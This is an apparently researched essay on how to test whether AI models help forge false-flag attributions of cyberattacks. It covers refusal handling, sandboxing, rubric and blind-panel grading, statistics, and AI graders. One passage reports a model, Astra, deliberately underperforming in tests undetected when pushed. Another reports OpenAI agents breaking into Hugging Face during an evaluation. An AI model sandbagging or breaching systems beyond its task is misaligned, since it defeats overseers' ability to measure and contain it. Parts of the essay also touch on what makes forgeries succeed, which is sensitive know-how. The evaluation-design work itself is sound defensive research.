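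The wording of a request strongly affects compliance. Models complied with 90% to 99% of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's questions when they were worded neutrally, and with 64% to 81% when they stated a malicious purpose. The same models complied with only 8% to 34% of a set of openly criminal requests from another benchmark. A false-flag test should therefore fix several wordings in advance and report a compliance rate for each. Much of the work of disguising an attack also looks innocent when split into small requests, because translating comments and planning timetables are everyday tasks.

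Because the group is invented, a model may recognise the scenario as an exercise and agree to help, but refuse if asked to frame a real organisation. A separate test could measure compliance alone by asking the model to do this, recording whether it agreed, and stopping it before it produced anything useful.

Refusals can leave a model's capability almost completely unknown. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 tasks and does 15 of the other 20 well. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 15%, if it would have failed every refused task, to 95%, if it would have done them all well. Leaving out the refusals gives 75%, but this is a good estimate only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the other 20.

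How a test handles refusals can make a large difference to the results. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 48% on one biology test, or 63% after adjusting for refusals. If the adjustment leaves out refused questions, Astra refused about a quarter of the questions. For some other biology tests, the company also reports results from a "helpful-only" version, which does not have the usual trained refusals. Using a helpful-only version would be the best way to measure what a model can do in a false-flag test.

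Outside researchers often can't get a model without cyber safeguards. Anthropic released one of its 2026 models as Fable 5, for general use with safeguards that block high-risk cyber tasks, and as Mythos 5, without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI planned to let only a group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work at first. A university team with only the public versions could measure how often the models agree to help disguise an attack, but might learn little about how well they could do it.

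Even a model that never refuses may do less than it can. OpenAI found that Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. This does not show that it does so unprompted. But a low score on a false-flag task would be more convincing if the testers had also tried to get the model's best work, for example by giving it good tools and several attempts.

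### Keeping the material safe

Participants and models should work on isolated computers with no internet access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI then imposed stricter controls on its training and testing. One of the exploit tests OpenAI used for Astra stays offline throughout each run, partly to leave fewer ways to escape. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes automated tests that run entirely offline and do not expose the model to sensitive exploit code.

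The material should also be useless outside the test. The "malware" could be an ordinary, harmless program, and the servers could have addresses that standards bodies reserve for examples. The designers should keep a digital fingerprint of every file so that security companies could recognise any that leaked. Even with harmless files, participants might learn a technique that also works with real malware, so the organisers should vet them and avoid telling them afterwards which forgeries fooled the graders.

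Test developers differ on how much to publish. Lukošiūtė and Swanda released their questions so that others could repeat the work, and argued that the misuse they described was already well documented. Irregular keeps its CyScenarioBench scenarios private, because a model that had seen them in training could pass from memory. For the same reason, the dossier would be of little use for testing later models once it was online.

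The most sensitive result of a false-flag test is the list of reasons why forgeries failed, since a forger could use it to avoid the same errors. The designers could publish the method, the number of participants, the compliance rates and the uplift for each kind of trace, but show the forgeries and the graders' detailed comments only to vetted reviewers. This would make the findings harder for other researchers to check, so at least one team of reviewers should have no financial ties to the company whose model is tested and should be free to publish any disagreement.

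## How graders judge whether the deception would survive

At the end of such a test, the designers have a set of case files and need to know whether the forgeries would have worked. They could ask an expert to score each forger's plan against a rubric, a list of qualities with points for each, or ask a panel of analysts to attribute the files without telling them which are forged. An AI model could do either job and would be much cheaper.

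As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial in which analysts attributed a mix of genuine attacks and forgeries, so the panel and worked example below are original proposals, as are the tasks the panel would grade.

### A score for the plan

A rubric for a false flag might give points for how closely each kind of trace fits the framed group, whether the traces agree with one another, and whether the plan deals with motive. Researchers have used similar criteria to judge analysts' work. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI models can do a threat analyst's daily job, from sorting articles to writing up who was behind an incident. It rejects automatic scores that count the words a report shares with a reference text, according to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026). Analysts instead judge reports on criteria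 such as factual accuracy, completeness of attribution and appropriate confidence.

The criterion about confidence is worth copying. A plan presented as certain to succeed should score lower than one with an acknowledged risk that a good investigator might wonder why that victim was chosen.

Grading plans with a rubric is quick and needs no cyber range. If a new model's plans score much better than its predecessor's, that is a reason to run a more expensive test. But the expert grading a plan already knows that it is a forgery and which group it is meant to frame, while an investigator has to decide who was responsible. The expert's score therefore reflects how much the attack would look like that group's work, and doesn't show whether the deception would survive an investigation.

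Graders can also score a plan too high if its flaws appear only in the finished files, as with the copied Rich header in Olympic Destroyer. Simple deceptions sometimes work, so graders can score those too low. In 2012, Turla used an ordinary Chinese program and led professional responders to investigate the wrong country, but a rubric that rewarded careful imitation would have given that deception few points.

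The designers could check their rubric by having a panel try to attribute attacks that follow some of the graded plans. If the high-scoring plans fooled the panel no more often than the low-scoring ones, the rubric would be useless for predicting which deceptions would succeed.

### Analysts who don't know which files are forgeries

In a blind panel, each analyst receives a case file and names who they think carried out the attack. Some files come from the framed group's genuine attacks and some from unrelated attacks by other groups. The rest are forgeries, half of them made with AI help. The people who run the sessions should not know which files are which either, since they might reveal the answer.

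The unrelated files show how often analysts wrongly blame the framed group. The genuine files show how often they correctly identify the group's own attacks, which limits how well a forgery can be expected to do. If analysts name the group in only 80% of its real attacks, they would also name it in about 80% of perfect imitations.

The analysts would need time to learn about the invented groups, because real investigators may have followed their suspects for years. The designers could give the analysts several solved cases, along with private notes on habits that the forgers' dossier leaves out. If only half the analysts received the notes, the designers could measure how much knowing those hidden habits helps to expose forgeries.

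For each file, analysts would divide 100% probability among the named groups and "someone else". They would state their confidence in the evidence separately, as American intelligence analysts do. They would keep a timed log of their reasoning so that the designers could see when anyone began to suspect a planted trace. The designers would not ask directly about planted traces until the last file, because asking earlier would make analysts look for forgeries in the remaining files.

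For the same reason, each analyst should judge only a few files, in random order and without being told the answers. No analyst should see two versions of the same attack.

A panel can test whether a deception misleads particular analysts who have certain evidence and limited time. This is a much closer measure of whether the deception would survive than a rubric score, but it is expensive, and its value still depends on how well the panel resembles the investigators a forger would face.

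### Methods that investigators already use

Analysts on the panel could use analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that the CIA veteran Richards Heuer made popular. They would list every reasonable explanation, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and look for contradictions. The best explanation would be the one with the fewest serious contradictions, even if another had more supporting evidence.

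| Evidence | Group A did it | Someone imitated A | Another attacker, no deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from a public tool that A uses | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A habit of A's that no one has published | Fits | Hard to explain | Hard to explain |
| A victim of no interest to A | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits |

The public tool fits every explanation, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly affect the conclusion. The unpublished habit and the unusual victim are more useful, but they conflict. The analyst has to decide whether it is more likely that an outsider learned the habit or that A had an unknown reason to attack this victim.

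Imitation is hard to rule out because a sufficiently capable imitator could have produced any evidence. Trend Micro does not let its analysts raise their confidence in an attribution while they cannot rule out an alternative. If a perfect imitator always counted as an alternative, they would never attribute anything. Graders should therefore ask what a realistic imitator could have known and obtained.

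Graders also need to consider innocent explanations. *False Flag Analysis*, a short manual for practitioners, recommends listing these before any deceptive ones and warns against assuming that every inconsistency is deception. Otherwise, an analyst might treat a borrowed tool or a spy's folder named after a target country as a planted clue.

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published its own attribution framework in July 2025. Its analysts check whether the methods in an attack make sense together, whether they match the suspected group's established habits, and whether the attacker seems to have chosen the victims to implicate somebody else. Panel members could do the same checks, and should write down every conflict between traces before they name a suspect, because an analyst who has already named one may be tempted to explain the conflicts away.

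Both companies also rate evidence with the Admiralty System, which gives each item a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. Unit 42 normally gives an A to telemetry, the records that security products collect from customers' computers. It gives an IP address a 4, "doubtfully true", because addresses change hands quickly. An analyst can raise the credibility rating if, for example, the address is written into malware that is actively communicating with it. Trend Micro rates a single IP address D4 and a custom malware loader, a program that installs other malware, A2. Trend Micro doesn't let analysts change these scores during an investigation.

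Fixed scores keep analysts from giving extra weight to evidence that supports their favourite theory. Trend Micro also assumes that attackers plant some evidence, so it gives easily faked items a low starting score. But its scores depend on the type of evidence, and AI could make one type easier to fake before anyone revises its score. A loader that a model copied from a published report might still start at A2, because custom tools used to take a lot of effort to develop.

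The letter rates how reliable the source is, but even reliable telemetry can only show that a program contained certain words, not whether the attacker put them there to deceive. The number rates how credible the information is. It is higher when the information is consistent with other information, and a skilled forger would make sure it was. Graders could add a third rating for how difficult the trace would be for an outsider to produce, and revise it as AI models improve.

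### Four measures of deception

The simplest measure is the share of files that analysts blame on the framed group. The designers should decide beforehand what counts as blame. For example, they might require an analyst to give the group a probability of at least 50% and rank it above every other suspect. Without a minimum, an analyst who thought the group was 35% likely could count as deceived because every other suspect was below that.

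The second measure is how much analysts' stated probabilities change. Analysts would give one set after reading the basic facts of the attack and another after examining the traces. If the average probability assigned to the framed group rose from 20% to 55% for files forged with AI, and from 20% to 40% for files forged without it, the model would have added 15 percentage points.

The designers should also track the probability the analyst assigns to the true attacker. A fall from 80% to 60% would stop a defender who retaliates only above 75%, even though the true attacker would still be the analyst's main suspect.

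Time to exposure is how long an analyst works on a forgery before identifying a planted trace and giving a valid reason for thinking it was planted. Requiring a reason excludes lucky guesses. Suppose ten analysts each spend up to eight hours on a forgery. Three expose it, after two, four and six hours, and the other seven don't. The average of the three times is four hours, which makes the forgery look weak. Reporting that 30% of analysts exposed it within eight hours is more accurate, since nobody knows how long the others would have needed.

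The last measure, agreement between graders, has to allow for chance. Suppose two analysts each blame the framed group in half their files and agree on 70% of them. They would agree on about 50% if they were guessing independently. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means graders agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Graders can all agree and still be wrong, because an excellent forgery could persuade every analyst to blame the same innocent group. The designers should therefore report grader agreement separately for genuine files and forgeries.

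### A worked example with ten files of each kind

Suppose that 40 participants or attack teams each produce one case file, and a different analyst judges each one. The results are invented.

| Kind of file | Files | Framed group named |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine attacks by the framed group | 10 | 8 |
| Forged with AI help | 10 | 5 |
| Forged without AI help | 10 | 3 |
| Unrelated attacks | 10 | 1 |

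The panel can recognise the framed group. If it were no more likely to name the group in genuine files than in unrelated ones, a gap as large as 8 to 1 would appear in only about one test in 200. Without this comparison, a low score for the forgeries could mean either that the analysts spotted the deception or that they couldn't identify any group.

The AI-assisted forgeries succeeded in 50% of files and the others in 30%, an uplift of 20 percentage points. That difference could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, shows that chance alone would divide the eight successes between two sets of ten files at least as unevenly as 5 to 3 about 65% of the time (p ≈ 0.65), because an even 4 to 4 split would happen only 35% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −20 to +53 points, so the model might have made the forgeries worse or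 helped a great deal.

The AI may still have made a difference. If it really raised the success rate from 30% to 50%, a test of this size would show a statistically significant difference only about 5% of the time. The designers would need roughly 90 files in each of the two groups of forgeries to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The difference between the 5 successful AI forgeries and the 8 genuine files is not statistically significant either (p ≈ 0.35). But the panel was too small to show that the two were equally convincing, so it would be true but misleading to report only that the panel did not "significantly" distinguish the forgeries from real attacks.

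A proper test would require a lot of grading. With 90 files in each of the two groups of forgeries, plus 30 genuine and 30 unrelated files, the panel would have 240 files to grade. If three analysts each spent half a day on every file, the grading alone would take 360 working days. Using one analyst per file would cut this to 120, but would provide no measure of agreement. A compromise would be to give only some files to several analysts. Making fewer forgeries and having more people read each one would be a poor way to save money, because ten opinions of the same bad forgery mostly provide information about that forgery.

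Asking analysts for a probability instead of a yes or no could reduce the number of files needed, because a probability contains more information. If their answers had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the designers would need only about 36 files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 20 points. The 30-point figure is a guess, which a small pilot could replace with an estimate.

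### How well AI models attribute attacks

AI graders are tempting because a panel is expensive. Published evidence suggests that they can be useful for ordinary attribution but may be poor at judging deception, though most of this evidence concerns models that have since been replaced.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 threat reports averaging about 3,000 words. The models had to extract facts such as which group was responsible. Without examples or extra training, they got the group right 87% to 89% of the time. Giving them examples reduced this to 82% to 84%, and further training on such reports reduced it to 68% to 80%.

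Human analysts had already investigated the attacks, so this was a reading exercise. Balassone and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI models produce unreliable attributions, but the models did not have to work out a culprit from raw evidence. In a separate task that came a little closer to testing their knowledge of suspects, the models correctly identified a group's country from its name and description 70% to 78% of the time.

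Mezzi and colleagues also criticise the models for inconsistency. They gave each model the same input ten times, with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. The widest confidence interval for any score was 0.02 when the models extracted facts, and 0.06 when they answered from memory. These intervals are small compared with the models' error rates. But individual answers may have changed more than the average scores did, because an answer that became wrong could cancel out one that became right. A test should therefore count how often an AI grader changes its verdict on the same file.

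Their results on confidence are more worrying. They calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the pieces of its answer, then measured the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right. For the names of groups in reports, the gap was 0.16, where 0 is perfect. For naming a group's type from memory, such as spy or criminal, it was 0.45. The gap alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In the worst case, further training left GPT-4o able to recall almost none of the software flaws that groups had exploited, and the gap was 0.91. With so few correct answers, a gap that large can only be overconfidence.

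An AI grader's stated probability needs checking before anyone treats it like an analyst's. One way to check is the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, counted as 1 if the named group was responsible and 0 if it wasn't. A grader that gives an innocent group 90% scores 0.81 for that answer, while one that gives it 60% scores 0.36, so a more confident mistake gets a higher, worse score.

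*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system designed for attribution. It searches a library of 2,199 threat reports for similar attacks, then has a language model name the most likely group and explain its choice. Rani and Shukla tested it without web access on evidence from 30 further reports that were too recent for the models to have seen in training. The best model, GPT-4o, named the right group in 19 of the 30 cases (63%), included it in its top two in 22, and named the right country in 26.

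With more than 150 groups to choose from, this is far better than guessing. But the measure was generous because it counted an answer as correct if any of three attempts was right, whereas a panel member would get only one attempt. An analyst had also already interpreted the evidence. In one case it included Crimson RAT, a malware program associated with the group APT36. The analyst who wrote the original report had recognised the program, but an investigator facing an imitation would first have to decide whether it was genuine.

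The system's high score for identifying countries is weak evidence that it would withstand a false flag. It blamed APT29 for an attack by APT28, both Russian, and Kimsuky for an attack by Lazarus, both North Korean. Such mistakes are understandable when nobody is trying to deceive the system. But a false flag could be designed to make it choose the wrong country, and Rani and Shukla did not test that.

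### A benchmark with false flags

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 900 cases where they had to decide whether a feature of an attack was a false flag, meaning it was intentionally misleading. The researchers reported the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's warnings that were right with the share of false flags it caught. They also tested how accurately models chose the responsible group from a list.

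| Model | False flag detection (F1) | Choosing the group (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.679 | 0.892 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.672 | 0.598 |
| DeepHat | 0.582 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.501 | 0.652 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.486 | 0.822 |
| Lily Cybersecurity | 0.286 | 0.413 |

The two columns use different measures, so 0.679 and 0.892 are not directly comparable, but the models' rankings are. Gemini 2.5 was second best of these six at choosing the group and second worst at detecting false flags, while Llama was nearly as good as GPT-5 at detecting them but poor at choosing the group. Test designers therefore should not pick an AI grader just because it is good at ordinary attribution. Specialised training didn't guarantee success either, since DeepHat and Lily are both cybersecurity models.

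The best false-flag score, GPT-5's, may not be impressive, depending on what share of the cases were false flags. If half were, a program that called every case a false flag would have an F1 of 0.667, almost the same as GPT-5's. If only a fifth were, that program would get 0.333, and GPT-5's score would look much better. Readers also need to know where the labels came from, because a benchmark based on published cases can label as false flags only those that somebody exposed, and it would count the successful ones as genuine.

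Meng and colleagues found that models often mistake superficial links for evidence about the attacker. In one example, an automated process merged two campaigns with different targets and malware because both had used a publicly available attack script and, for a time, the same IP addresses from a hosting company. A forger would want an investigator to make this kind of mistake, and an AI grader that made it would overestimate how well the forgery would work against people.

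A more recent result also suggests caution. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, none of the models in *CyberThreat-Eval* wrote up complex attributions to a standard that analysts would accept. They were adequate at deciding which of 488 articles were relevant, but did worse when they had to follow up sources and write a report. The survey calls this the most realistic evaluation it examined, but notes that other researchers cannot fully repeat it because the benchmark came from a single organisation and its expert criteria were only partly public.

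### AI models as judges

An AI grader could score rubrics instead of attributing attacks, but it may reward good writing over good reasoning. Rani and Shukla asked GPT-4o to rate the explanations their system gave for its attributions. Its average ratings were between 8.6 and 8.9 out of ten for fluency, coherence and informativeness, and about 7 for clarity, but none of these categories measures correctness. The explanation for blaming APT29 instead of APT28 was fluent and mentioned real habits of both groups, so a judge using these categories could give it high marks.

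Meng and colleagues had both GPT-5 and human annotators classify the reasons for models' mistakes. GPT-5 attributed 10.3% of the failures to the model assuming that two things were related because a report mentioned them together, compared with 4.1% for the humans. It attributed 14.4% to rigid use of familiar patterns, compared with 7.6% for the humans. Meng and colleagues thought that AI judges tended to find patterns that sounded plausible but had no support in the particular case. In a false-flag test, this could lead to an AI judge reporting deception where there was none.

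Four models classified each case, then classified it again after seeing one another's answers. People then checked the cases where the models' answers differed or changed, which were fewer than 2% of the total at this stage. The resulting classifications were closer to the humans' than those from GPT-5 alone.

A similar arrangement could make a false-flag test cheaper, but agreement between models would be weaker evidence there because the cases, unlike those in an ordinary classification task, are designed to mislead. A good forgery might fool all four models in the same way, and no person would then check it. The designers should therefore have people examine a random sample of the files on which the models agree.

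The designers should also avoid grading forgeries with the model that helped make them, since it might overrate how convincing its own work is. They should compare the AI grader with the panel on the same files. If the grader attributed roughly the same genuine and forged files to the framed group as the analysts did, it could grade many more files of that kind. The designers would need to repeat the comparison whenever they changed the model, the groups or the type of evidence.

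### Suspicion and missing evidence

Analysts who know an experiment is about false flags will be unusually suspicious. When Simko and colleagues studied forged code, a warning made people better at rejecting forgeries but worse at accepting genuine programs. Telling the panel nothing would also be somewhat unrealistic, because professional investigators already expect some deception. The best compromise is to give half the panel a general warning and report each half's results separately.

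The genuine files help show whether analysts are recognising forgeries or are just more suspicious of every file. In the worked example, analysts named the framed group in 8 genuine files and 5 AI-assisted forgeries. If warned analysts named it in 5 genuine files and 2 forgeries, the forgeries would appear less successful, but the gap would still be three files. The warning would have made the analysts more reluctant to blame the group, but no better at recognising a forgery.

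Case files also leave out much of what a real investigator has. A security company can search telemetry from many customers for other attacks by the same people, and it can wait for them to make a mistake. Unit 42 normally observes a set of related attacks for at least six months before it treats them as the work of one temporary group. It first described the Bookworm malware in 2015 but did not finish linking it to Stately Taurus, a Chinese group, until 2025, according to its case study. A forgery that fools a grader who has only one case file might therefore fail when investigators can compare it with a later attack.

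Governments may also have intercepted messages or informants. A panel without such evidence can still represent private companies, journalists and the public, who rarely see it. To represent a government, the designers could give some analysts a report from an invented informant, with a stated reliability, and see whether it changed their minds. Some of these reports should be wrong, so that the analysts don't learn to trust them completely.

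Missing evidence probably makes forgeries look more successful than they would be against a well-equipped investigator. But panel members also lack some of the pressures that lead real investigators to wrong conclusions, such as a client demanding an answer, a rival company about to publish first, or a government that would welcome a particular culprit. These two effects work in opposite directions, and there is no good evidence about which is larger.

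### How long the deception has to last

A false flag has to last only as long as the attacker needs people to believe it. An attacker who wants two countries to fight may need only two days. Kaspersky published proof of the forgery in Olympic Destroyer 27 days after the attack, which was soon enough for anyone planning sanctions or an indictment but would have been too late for a government deciding that weekend whether to retaliate.

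The designers could reproduce this by releasing the evidence in stages. Analysts might receive the malware and the victim's first account on the first day, server records on the third, and a comparison with older attacks after a week. At each stage, they would estimate again how likely each group was to be responsible. Suppose 80% of them blame the framed group on the first day, 60% on the third and 10% after a week. A grader who looked only at the final answers would call the forgery a failure, but an attacker trying to provoke immediate retaliation might already have succeeded.
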